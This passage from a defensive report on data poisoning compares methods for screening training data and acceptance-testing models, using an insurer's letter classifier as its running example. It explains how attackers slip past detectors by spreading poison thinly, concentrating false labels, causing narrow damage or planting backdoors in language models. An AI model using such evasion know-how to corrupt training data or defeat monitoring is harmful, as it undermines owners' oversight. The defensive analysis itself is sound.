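| 25 | About 11 | Some 33 sites with seven or more flags, 25 of them bad |
| 250 | About 2 | More than 26,000 clean sites with at least as many |

In the second case, the 33 sites have about 330 flags in total, which take five and a half hours to read instead of 1,700 hours. In the third case, grouping doesn't help. An attacker can therefore defeat grouping by using more sites, but has to obtain and maintain them, and each one may leave a trace.

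This calculation treats false alarms as random. In practice, they tend to cluster on legitimate but unusual sites, such as an archive of dialect poetry, so the reviewer would have more than eight clean sites to check. But a person can usually clear a whole site after reading a few pages. The insurer could group its flags by labeller, batch and week.

### Duplicates and sudden concentrations

The same grouping can reveal suspicious data without a filter. A program can find exact copies by hashing every item and listing those with identical hashes. To find near copies, it splits each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and measures how many runs two texts share. It then counts items per source, account and day and compares the counts with the usual ones. An unusual count of this kind exposed the ransomware samples on VirusTotal.

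Checking the size of training examples is also useful. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested a form of model erosion meant to make a spam filter so unreliable that its owner would switch it off. The attacker sent emails long enough to contain most of the common words in English. Training on these emails as spam led the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When the attacker controlled 1 per cent of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail.

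The attack caused general damage with relatively few messages, but they were very long. When they made up 2 per cent of the mailbox, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, or about 86 per cent of the total. A simple limit on message length would have stopped them.

These counts don't measure whether an item is true. They miss an attacker who writes varied items of normal length from many accounts. They also flag a lot of innocent text, because websites often copy licences, recipes and news agency stories.

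### Outliers and disputed labels

An outlier test needs no labels. It turns each item into a list of numbers and flags the items that lie far from the rest. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, a 2022 paper on tracing a model's behaviour to its data, points out that such tests can select harmless outliers. They also miss bad items that resemble good ones.

Label-disagreement tests suit the insurer's problem better. The insurer splits its letters into five parts, trains a model on four of them, and has it predict the department for each letter in the fifth. It repeats this with each part held out in turn, so every letter gets a prediction from a model that never trained on that letter's label. The simplest rule flags every letter whose predicted department differs from the recorded one.

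Confident learning, which *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) calls one of the most prominent methods, is more selective. It sets a separate threshold for each department, usually the model's average confidence in that department across the letters labeled with it. If a letter is labeled "billing" but the model's confidence in "claims" is above the claims threshold, the method counts the label as a probable error. Adding up these cases gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong and which departments get confused.

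Recent results vary widely. The first four rows below come from *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026), which tested Cleanlab, a popular confident learning program, on images with deliberately falsified labels. The last row comes from *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which reviewed the labels of 40,000 scanned document pages and found 11.8 per cent of them wrong or doubtful. The false alarm rates are calculated from the other figures.

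| Data | Wrong labels | Method | Catch rate | Precision | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 5% | Cleanlab | 96.9% | 95.5% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 5% | Cleanlab | 93.7% | 52.9% | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-100, larger photographs | 5% | Cleanlab | 83.4% | 25.4% | 12.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 40% | Cleanlab | 84.9% | 72.9% | 21.1% |
| RVL-CDIP, scanned pages | 11.8% | Simple disagreement | 23.5–38.4% | 38.3–53.3% | 3–8% |

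The two ImageNet-100 rows show the rarity problem in real measurements. Cleanlab raised false alarms less often when 5 per cent of labels were wrong than when 40 per cent were, but only a quarter of its flags were correct at 5 per cent, compared with nearly three-quarters at 40 per cent.

Of the data tested here, the scanned pages most resemble the insurer's letters, and the results on them are the worst. With its default settings, confident learning found less than a quarter of the wrong labels and underestimated their number by a factor of two to six. This is probably because people mislabel pages that are hard to classify, where a model also has low confidence, whereas researchers usually falsify labels at random, including on easy pictures. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would also choose the hard pages.

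A newer test may give reviewers fewer false alarms to check. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compared confident learning, which needed four further training runs, with an audit that examines 5,000 training examples using only the finished model. On two sets of food photographs, 74 to 95 per cent of the audit's flags were right, compared with 46 to 80 per cent of confident learning's. Both methods tended to underestimate how many labels were wrong, and the audit's estimate was sometimes further off.

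All these tests can fail badly when an attacker concentrates the false labels on similar examples. In the earlier example of 3,000 similar letters, 2,000 of which carry the same false label, each of the five models learns the false label. The test then passes the 2,000 false labels and flags the 1,000 correct ones. If the insurer let a program relabel the flagged letters automatically, all 3,000 would carry the false label.

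### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

In a backdoor attack, every poisoned example contains the trigger, so a model trained on these examples learns to respond to it strongly. The model also tends to have similar internal representations of the poisoned examples, even when people see nothing odd in them. Two methods from 2018 exploit this, and both begin by training a model on the suspect data.

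Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take the list of numbers that a late layer of the model produces for each example. This list is the example's representation, R(x). They handle each label separately:

1. Calculate the average representation, R̄, of all the examples with that label.
2. Subtract the average from each representation.
3. Find the direction, *v*, along which the results vary most.
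4. Give each example a score for how far it lies from the average in that direction:

   τᵢ = [(R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v]²

5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

If each representation had only two numbers, the average were (0, 0), and *v* pointed along the first axis, an example at (1, 3) would score 1 and an example at (5, 1) would score 25. If a trigger has moved a group of examples far along the first axis, their scores will be unusually high.

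The method removes clean examples by design. For each label, it removes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender expects. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so a defender who expects up to 250 poisoned pictures per label would remove 3,750 pictures. If only one label had been poisoned, at least 3,500 of them would be clean, or about 7 per cent of the training set.

Poisoned examples are harder to detect with this method too when they are rare. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate clean and poisoned examples if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is a limit on the variance within each group and ε is the poisoned share of the examples with that label. The guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when the share is 5 per cent, and about 77σ apart when it is 0.1 per cent. The method may still work at smaller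 distances, but the proof does not cover them.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also work label by label. They compress the activations (the numbers in the model's last hidden layer) and use a standard program to divide them into two clusters. Examples with a clean label tended to split into clusters of similar size, while a poisoned label had a small cluster containing nearly all the poison. Because the program always produces two clusters, the defender also needs to check the size of the smaller cluster or the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Chen and colleagues suggest suspecting a label when that score is above 0.10 to 0.15. The slowest check is to train a model without the suspect cluster and see whether it gives the cluster's examples the same labels they have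 in the dataset.

Both methods did very well in their original tests but do much worse against newer attacks and on less tidy data. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, compared 13 detectors on ten backdoor attacks. They also varied the number of examples per label, because most tests use equal numbers and real datasets rarely have them. The figures below are for the simplest attack, a small patch added to CIFAR-10 pictures.

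| Largest class compared with the smallest | Spectral signatures: caught / false alarms | Activation clustering: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 93.1% / 5.6% | 97.8% / 2.8% |
| Twice as large | 55.6% / 1.2% | 56.1% / 16.1% |
| 100 times as large | 29.7% / 5.3% | 39.2% / 0.4% |

Even a twofold difference in size lowered each method's detection rate by about 40 percentage points. Across all ten attacks at that imbalance, spectral signatures caught 8 to 62 per cent of poisoned pictures, and clustering caught 4 to 67 per cent. The insurer's departments surely differ in size by more than a factor of two.

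Lin and colleagues' own detector adds random noise to each picture and measures how far the model's probabilities move. A trigger keeps the model's answer stable despite the noise, so the detector treats a picture as suspect if the probabilities move unusually little. With the twofold imbalance, it caught 87 to 97 per cent of poisoned pictures, with false alarm rates of 3 to 25 per cent. With the hundredfold imbalance, it caught 52 to 100 per cent. The detector is a clear improvement, but it needs 100 pictures known to be clean. Even at its lowest false alarm rate, it would flag 3 million clean items in a dataset of 100 million.

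High scores in older papers may also reflect high poisoning rates. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), which tests trained models, notes that the original papers on competing methods used much higher poisoning rates and reported much higher detection rates.

### Starting from a few known bad examples

A defender who has found some poisoned data can search for more like it. Han and colleagues' detector, SAGE, needs only 22 checked pictures from CIFAR-10, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed to be poisoned. It compares every other picture with these and removes those that resemble the poisoned ones more than the clean ones. The main test covered three attacks at three strengths, with 500 poisoned pictures out of 50,000. The poisoned pictures all had correct labels and were meant to make the model misclassify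 one chosen picture.

| Detector | Bad pictures found, of 500 | Total removed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 480–500 | 769–995 | 0.6–1.0% |
| Deep k-NN | 19–219 | 205–406 | 0.4% |
| Meta-Sift | 24–105 | 1,000 | 1.8–2.0% |
| EPIC | 57–481 | 9,190–20,174 | 18–41% |

The other three need no confirmed examples of poison. Deep k-NN flags a picture if its label differs from the labels of most similar pictures, Meta-Sift ranks pictures by how clean they seem, and EPIC drops pictures that affect training differently from the others. SAGE performs far better than these three, yet 35 to 51 per cent of the pictures it removed were clean. At the same false alarm rates, SAGE would have removed about 270 to 510 clean pictures if only five had been poisoned.

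In a separate test of four backdoor attacks, activation clustering nearly eliminated one but barely affected the other three, which still succeeded on 89 to 94 per cent of test pictures. SAGE reduced the success rates of those three to between 27 and 46 per cent. In their survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) consider most defences of this kind largely ineffective against stealthy backdoors and against poisoned data with correct labels.

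SAGE's accuracy also depends on how the checked examples are chosen. When Han and colleagues picked the clean ones at random rather than evenly across the classes, SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 pictures instead of about 200. Many other detectors rely on a larger sample that the defender believes to be clean. Han and colleagues cite a test of five such detectors, whose performance collapsed when less than 1 per cent of that sample was poisoned. The trusted sample therefore needs the same protection as the rest of the baseline.

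### Why backdoor detectors miss general corruption

Methods that look for a trigger detect little when the data contains none. If a careless or hostile labeller assigns letters to departments at random, the false labels have nothing in common, so they don't produce a direction or cluster of their own. Lin and colleagues' noise test has the same limitation, because there is no trigger to keep the model's answer constant. But hundreds of complaints consistently mislabelled as sales enquiries could form a separate cluster under "sales", as long as they were still a minority there.

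Conversely, Tran and colleagues found that statistical methods designed for attacks that lower accuracy could not reliably find the examples behind a backdoor. So a screening plan needs both kinds of method, and a good score on one kind of attack is no evidence about the other. For an owner worried about erosion, the label tests are more relevant than most of the research on poisoning detection.

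### Language models as judges

A language model can read each item and judge, for instance, whether a letter belongs to the claims department or whether code does what its comment describes. No other automatic method here considers meaning in this way. The compute required grows with the amount of text. Reading 100,000 letters takes little compute, but 100 million documents of the length used in the dose experiment come to 168 billion tokens, more than half the amount used to train the largest model in that experiment.

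Accuracy depends heavily on the information the judge has. *Adjudicator* (2025) tested judges on 1,000 product listings, half of them in the wrong category. A single language model caught 38 per cent of the errors, and 66 per cent of the listings it flagged were in fact miscategorised. A group of models that discussed each listing caught 45 per cent of the errors. When the group could also consult a knowledge graph, a map of how the categories relate to one another, it caught 98 per cent with almost no false alarms. Most of the improvement came from the map. The insurer could similarly list the kinds of letter each department handles.

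Half of those listings were wrong, which makes precision look higher than it would on data with fewer errors. The single model's figures imply a false alarm rate of about 20 per cent. If 2 per cent of the insurer's labels were false, such a judge would flag about 760 false labels and 19,000 correct ones. Even for the nearly perfect result, a test on 500 correct listings can't rule out a false alarm rate of half a per cent, which would mean half a million false flags on 100 million documents.

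Judges also differ greatly in how much harmful content they catch. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested three small language models on 596 chatbot answers that people had already classified. The models caught 6, 17 and 65 per cent of the harmful content, while a model trained specifically for the task caught 97 per cent. The test used chatbot answers, not training data, and larger models would probably do better. The results are still a good reason to test a judge on a few hundred labelled items before relying on it.

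With those measurements, even a mediocre judge can help estimate how much of a dataset is bad. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct a judge's raw count for its known errors. Applied to screening, if a judge flags a share *p* of all items, the estimated share of bad ones is

b = (p − f) / (c − f)

Suppose a judge has a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and it flags 6,500 of the insurer's letters. Then *b* is (0.065 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 2 per cent. The insurer would know that about 2,000 labels are false, though not which ones. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. If that rate is really 6 per cent, the estimate falls to 0.7 per cent.

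Attackers can also make poisoned data that passes content filters, including language-model judges. Studies from 2026 that found this include Draganov, Dur and colleagues' *Phantom Transfer* and *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*.

### Training with and without a batch

The most direct test for general corruption is to train a model with the suspect data, train another without it, and compare their errors. Nelson and colleagues called this "reject on negative impact". For a batch *B*, the impact is the average increase in errors over *k* trials:

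I(B) = (1/k) × {[E₁(T₁ + B) − E₁(T₁)] + … + [Eₖ(Tₖ + B) − Eₖ(Tₖ)]}

In each trial, *T* is a small training sample, and E(*T*) is the number of errors that a model trained on *T* makes on a separate test set. The owner rejects the batch if I(B) is above a chosen threshold.

Nelson and colleagues tested one email at a time, in five trials with 20 training messages and 50 test messages. Each dictionary email caused an average of at least 6.8 additional errors on legitimate mail, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages caused more than 4.4. Any threshold between those figures caught every attack email without a false alarm. The small training sample made each email's effect large enough to measure, because one email added to 20 makes up nearly 5 per cent of the messages. One email among 10,000 would have changed almost nothing.

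The insurer can also test letters in batches. Testing every letter separately would take over half a million training runs, which is why Chen and colleagues dismiss the method for large neural networks. Testing the contractor's 40 batches takes only 205 runs, because every batch is compared with the same five models trained without a batch. Suppose each trial adds a batch of 2,500 letters to 2,500 that the insurer has checked by hand. If all 2,000 false labels are in one batch, they make up 40 per cent of the combined set, and the errors should rise clearly. If the attacker spread them evenly across the batches, they make up 1 per cent of each combined set, and any effect will probably be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

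*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) found that the test generally works against indiscriminate attacks but misses most items whose individual effect is small. An attacker who knows about the test can therefore get past it by making each item less harmful. The test also failed against Nelson and colleagues' second attack, which aimed to block one particular future email and had no visible effect on other mail.

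Backdoors pass screening for the same reason. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), falsified labels visibly lowered accuracy. Backdoors changed accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 1.15 percentage points, yet they worked at least 96 per cent of the time in every test.

A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a batch is bad either, because training on the first letters about a new kind of policy may worsen results on older letters. Before testing, the insurer has to check the labels on the test letters by hand, because false labels there could hide the damage from a bad batch.

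A batch's effect can also depend on the other training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data with little effect when tested alone can take effect once mixed with clean data. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* partly addresses this by training models on many random combinations of the data and estimating the average effect of including each source. This takes more training runs and can detect only changes in behaviour that the owner has thought to measure.

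## Testing a model before it is accepted

After training, the owner can measure directly whether the model has got worse, even if screening missed an attack. Banerjee and Aarne expect benchmarks and performance monitoring to reveal sabotage fairly easily, and crude changes to the weights to show up as a jump in the loss. Developers can see such a jump because they save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and record each one's loss on separate validation text.

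Banerjee and Aarne are right about large, sudden damage that affects every subject. But an attacker who wants to erode confidence can choose small damage, or large damage limited to a few kinds of case. Whether a test reveals such damage depends on what the owner compares the model with and how many questions the test contains.

### Loss curves and checkpoints

A loss curve shows damage that occurs between one checkpoint and the next. If poisoned data was in the training set from the start, it affects the whole curve, and the developer has no clean version of the same run to compare it with. An earlier run on similar data is a rough substitute. In the noise experiments described earlier, making 5 per cent of the tokens random raised the loss on clean text by 0.2 per cent, which would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary difference between two runs.

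Developers can learn more from checkpoints if they record each checkpoint's hash with its validation loss and recompute both before accepting the final model. If the hash has changed, somebody has altered or replaced the file since training. If the hash is the same but the loss has risen, the weights are unchanged, so the fault is probably in the validation text, the scoring program or the log.

Neither check shows what happened during training between two checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the weights change constantly during this time, so there is no stable hash to check against. They suggest making training runs exactly repeatable, or storing the weights, data and random seeds of every step, though they expect storage to become a bottleneck. They also want developers to run automated tests at every stage of training, which would help trace a fault to the stage that caused it.

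People who buy or download a finished model usually don't get its loss curve, so the insurer has to judge such a model by its answers.

### Comparing the new model with a trusted one

A single score means little without something to compare it with. A sound acceptance test compares the new model with an older one that the owner has reason to trust:

1. Keep the trusted model in working order, along with its hash.
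2. Collect a private test set that neither the suppliers of the training data nor the people who train the model can see.
3. Before running anything, choose the slices to score separately and the largest fall that would be acceptable.
4. Run the trusted model twice and count how many of its answers change from right to wrong or back.
5. Run the new model on the same items and compare the two models item by item, in total and in each slice.
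6. Before release, check that the file about to go into service has the same hash as the file that passed.

The fourth step matters because a language model can give different answers on different runs even when nobody has changed it. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 25,282 benchmark questions. When they ran it again, 1.3 per cent of its answers flipped between right and wrong. Changing the software or hardware flipped up to 2.8 per cent. The total score hardly changed, because about as many answers improved as got worse.

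*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method of Kaplan's that uses such a rerun to check the test itself, since any "decline" it finds must be a false alarm. The method also includes positive controls, which are cases with a known effect that the test should detect. The insurer could make one by training a copy of its model on 2,000 labels that it has deliberately falsified. If that copy passes the test, an attacker's version probably would too.

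Kübler and colleagues compare the new model with the trusted one by adapting a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test ignores every item that both models get right or both get wrong. Among the remaining items, let *b* be the number that only the trusted model gets right and *c* the number that only the new model gets right. If the models are equally good, each of these items is equally likely to count towards *b* or *c*, like the toss of a fair coin. Suppose *b* is 78 and *c* is 47. A fair coin tossed 125 times gives 78 or more heads less than 0.5% of the time, so the new model is almost certainly worse.

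The models in the study had lost accuracy because they were compressed to make them cheaper to run, not because anyone had attacked them. The test found a fall of 0.79 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.61 points in a 70-billion-parameter model, with very strong evidence for both. A rule of thumb that treats any fall under two points as negligible would have passed both models. Kübler and colleagues also report detecting a fall of 0.3 points, but the evidence for it is weaker. They raise an alarm if any of three related tests gives a result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, and the lowest figure was 2.5 per cent. Allowing for the three tests, that figure could be as high as 7.5 per cent, which is above the threshold.

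### How many test items it takes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items a test needs. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall (80 per cent power), with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, it comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d² ≈ 7.85 × V / d²

where *d* is the size of the fall and *V* is the variance, which measures how much chance affects the comparison on each item. Suppose the insurer wants to notice a fall from 90 to 89 per cent, so *d* is 0.01. If each model answers its own random sample of letters, the variances of the two scores add up:

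V = 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.1879

and the test needs about 14,700 letters per model. If both models answer the same letters, only the ones on which they differ matter. With differences on 4 per cent of letters,

V = 0.04 − 0.01² = 0.0399

and about 3,100 letters are enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this kind of paired comparison as a general rule because it makes a test more powerful at no extra cost.

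The insurer has to check the assumed 4 per cent. Retraining changes a model more than rerunning it does, and one compressed model in Kübler and colleagues' paper differed from the original on 12.6 per cent of questions. The more answers change for harmless reasons, the harder it is to detect a small real decline.

Narrow damage is even harder to see in an overall score. If accuracy falls by 20 percentage points on letters that make up 2 per cent of the mail, overall accuracy falls by 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 percentage points.

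| Fall to detect | Comparison | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 89% overall | Separate items | 14,700 per model |
| 90% to 89% overall | Same items, models differ on 10% | 7,800 |
| 90% to 89% overall | Same items, models differ on 4% | 3,100 |
| 90% to 89.6% overall | Separate items | 90,000 per model |
| 90% to 89.6% overall | Same items, models differ on 4% | 19,600 |
| 90% to 70% in one slice | Separate items from that slice | 60 per model |

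The last three rows describe the same damage. The insurer needs 90,000 letters per model to detect it in the overall result, but only 60 if it already groups that kind of letter separately.

A test with related items measures performance less precisely than one with the same number of independent items. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the true standard error (the typical size of chance variation in a score) was three times the figure calculated without accounting for the grouping. Offsetting this would take nine times as many items. The insurer's test set would have the same problem if it contained dozens of letters from one customer, or many copies of one law firm's template.

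A very small test will rarely detect a fall in accuracy, so finding no significant fall doesn't prove that the model is sound. Kaplan's method therefore fixes equivalence bounds in advance. Suppose the insurer can tolerate a fall of up to one point. If both models are tested on the same 3,100 letters and their results differ on 4 per cent of them, the margin of error is about 0.7 points either way. If the new model's score equals the old one's, the true fall is very probably less than one point, and the insurer can accept the model. If the new score is half a point lower, the fall is not statistically significant, but the true fall could be as much as 1.2 points, so the insurer needs to test more letters before deciding.

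### Choosing the slices beforehand

An owner who searches the results for a slice that got worse will usually find one. With 20 slices and a 5 per cent false alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. *evalci* (2026), a free program for comparing language models, corrects for this with standard methods such as Holm's. Holm's method sorts the slices by strength of evidence and tests the strongest at a threshold of 5 per cent divided by 20. If that slice passes, the method tests the next at 5 per cent divided by 19, and so on until one fails. The correction applies to every comparison the user ran, including any the user would prefer not to report.

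This is practical. At the strictest threshold, detecting a 20-point fall takes about 110 letters per slice, so 20 slices need about 2,200 letters. That is fewer than the insurer needs to detect a one-point fall in the total.

Damage is harder to find when the attacker has chosen a slice that the owner never defined. No list covers every possible slice, but the insurer could start with letters where a mistake would do the most harm, letters of kinds that are rare in the training data, and letters whose labels came from one contractor or team. Damage can be very local. In *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), researchers flipped labels for one protein domain in the data used to adapt a DNA model, and the model became worse at classifying that domain.

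Kübler and colleagues' "max drop" test is a partial remedy. It finds the task with the strongest evidence of decline and calculates how often chance alone would produce evidence that strong. One compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter model had lost only 0.11 points overall. It passed the pooled test, which treats all the questions as one large set, but the max drop test flagged it. They tried ten versions of that model, so one such result could be luck. The test is also limited to the tasks that somebody has defined.

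They also suggest shortening tests by removing questions whose answers rarely change between right and wrong. Over ten runs of a 12,032-question benchmark with some randomness added, the model was always right or always wrong on 5,604 questions. Dropping those questions is sensible when testing for the effects of compression, which mostly changes answers that were already close, but it is a bad idea when testing for an attack, because an attacker can make a model wrong about something it used to get right every time.

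### Two thousand false articles about vaccines

An experiment by Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, is the best-known case of narrow damage that benchmarks missed. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they used The Pile, a common training dataset for language models, and generated 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent) with vaccine misinformation, which took 2,000 articles. The resulting model produced 4.8 per cent more harmful content.

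*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, reports that the poisoned model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. This is unsurprising, because errors on one narrow topic barely affect the overall score. If ten of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are about vaccines and the poisoned model is five percentage points worse on those ten, it loses half a question on average. Benchmarks also mostly have the model pick an answer, whereas Alber and colleagues found the harm by giving the model prompts meant to draw out bad advice.

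A tester who thought to ask the model about vaccines could have found the damage. For example, if the share of harmful answers to vaccine prompts rose from 10 to 15 per cent, about 680 prompts per model would be enough to detect the increase. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on general benchmarks, but much weaker evidence that testing cannot detect such poisoning.

Alber and colleagues judged the model's answers automatically by checking them against a knowledge graph of medical concepts. The check caught 91.9 per cent of harmful answers, with an F1 score of 85.7 per cent. F1 combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flagged answers that were harmful, so these figures imply a precision of about 80 per cent. Precision would be lower in everyday use if harmful answers were rarer there than in the experiment. The check also can't correct advice on anything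 missing from the graph.

Such a checker is more useful for comparing two models than for judging one. With a catch rate *c* and a false alarm rate *f*, it flags a share f + b × (c − f) of answers when the share of harmful ones is *b*. Subtracting the old model's figure from the new one's gives

change in flags = (c − f) × change in harmful answers

and the false alarms cancel out. An imperfect checker therefore makes a decline look somewhat smaller than it is but doesn't invent one, provided that it makes the same kinds of mistake on both models.

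Testers can also overlook evidence of compromise in benchmark scores. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026), a paper on health systems, describes compromised models as indistinguishable from clean ones under standard tests. That depends partly on how carefully the tester compares them. Suppose a clean model scores 73 per cent on a medical exam of 4,000 questions and a poisoned one scores 70. The scores look similar, but chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100. Fine-tuning alone can lower scores, so the gap wouldn't prove poisoning, but it would be a good reason to look for the cause.

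### Security alerts and a weak baseline

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) studies a model that classifies security alerts as malicious or benign. In its scenario, a short-staffed team downloads a fine-tuned model because it beats the team's current one on a benchmark, but an attacker has trained the new model to dismiss every alert about a user called Alice.

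Karlsen and Eilertsen built 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 of them benign. To make the poisoned training set, they added 100 malicious alerts about Alice labeled "benign". They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 4 billion, on the clean and the poisoned data.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary alerts | Malicious alerts about Alice called benign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, not fine-tuned | 18.0% | 0% |
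| Llama, clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen, not fine-tuned | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

They emphasise that the poisoned models scored about 4.5 times as high as the originals, so a team would gladly adopt them, but the originals were a very poor baseline. The poisoned Llama scored 13 points lower than the clean fine-tuned one, a clear difference even on a test of about 100 alerts. For Qwen the gap was about three points, which could easily be due to chance on a test that small.

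A simpler possible explanation for the figures is that both poisoned models called every alert benign and the original Qwen called every alert malicious. This would explain why the two poisoned models have exactly the same accuracy, and why 82.7 and 17.3 add up to 100. If so, the attack broke the models completely instead of creating a blind spot for one user, and the accuracy figure hid this because most of the alerts were benign. Scoring malicious and benign alerts separately would show whether this happened, since a model that calls everything benign gets none of the malicious alerts right.

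If an attacker managed to create a blind spot for a single user, the team could look for it without labelling more alerts. It could copy a malicious alert, change only the user's name, and check whether the model's output changes. Repeating this with a few alerts for every user in the company takes only computing time. The test would miss a blind spot tied to a detail that the team didn't think to vary.

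### Looking for backdoors

A backdoored model passes all of these comparisons unless a test item happens to contain the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne therefore consider output testing alone inadequate and want auditors to examine the model's weights and internal workings as well.

The best evidence on how well such testing works comes from a research programme of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare, but the signs become too faint in large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most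 successful approach in the programme's competitions. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved problem. They also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that models develop by learning wrong shortcuts from ordinary data, so a positive result doesn't prove that someone attacked the model.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger. It gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, because backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. It then searches the fragments for phrases that capture the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors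 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Those are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 20 per cent. The scanner needs access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion weights and advises against relying on it alone.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, question whether models always memorise the poisoned examples they are trained on. When they tested Microsoft's scanner on a model they had backdoored themselves, they found only weak evidence of such memorisation. Their own method takes a public model they assume is clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. It then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ.

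In one test, a model produced a villain's quotation whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. Prompts containing that trigger stood out by 204 standard deviations, while prompts that only came close to it stood out by 3.7. A defender who doesn't know the trigger will mostly have to rely on the close prompts. The researchers added a few groups of these to their pool of 518 by hand, reasoning that any large collection would include some. That assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for a password made up by an attacker.

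### When the test set is corrupted

All the comparisons above assume that the labels in the test set are correct. Suppose the insurer tests on 3,100 letters, and 62 of them, all of one kind, have the same false label that the attacker planted in the training data. The trusted model sends 56 of the 62 to the right department, and the scoring program marks all 56 wrong. The new model has learned the false label, so it sends all 62 to the wrong department, and the program marks all 62 correct. If the two models do equally well on the other letters, the new model appears about two percentage points better but is actually 1.8 points worse.

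McNemar's test makes this mistake look more convincing. At least 56 letters count in the new model's favour and none against it, so the improvement appears almost certain. A larger test set from the same source would make the wrong conclusion appear even more certain. Random errors in the test labels do much less harm, because they usually count against both models.

Owners can themselves put false labels in the test set by testing on a random part of poisoned training data. A random tenth of Karlsen and Eilertsen's poisoned dataset would contain about ten false labels among 110 alerts. A model that ignored Alice's alerts but was otherwise perfect would score 100 per cent on it, while a model that classified every alert correctly would score about 91 per cent.

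The test set should therefore come from people who did not work on the training data. At thirty seconds a letter, two of the insurer's clerks could each label 3,100 letters in about 26 hours and then discuss any they labeled differently. Old letters are especially useful because the file shows which department eventually handled the matter, whatever label the contractor gave. The insurer can then hash the test set and the scoring program and restrict access to both.

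The test set needs to be secret as well as accurate, because anyone who has seen its letters can train a model to do well on them and badly on others. Adding a few hundred newly labelled letters at each test helps detect this. If a model does much better on the old letters than on the new ones, somebody may have trained it on the old ones, although a change in the mail could also explain the difference.

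The comparison will miss errors caused by poisoned labels if the trusted model was trained on the same labels as the new one, because both will give the same wrong answers. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers, so that staff can check one system's output against another's. The insurer could do the same on a small scale by running a second supplier's model on its test letters and having a clerk read those where that model's answer differs from the answers of both its own models.

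## Watching a model in use for slow decline

A model that passed every test when it entered service can still get worse. Its owner may retrain it on corrupted feedback, attackers may start sending it adversarial inputs, or the work it handles may change. NSA lists data drift as a risk in the last two of six stages in an AI system's life, deployment and operation. It also asks owners to verify a model again each time they add new data or user feedback to it.

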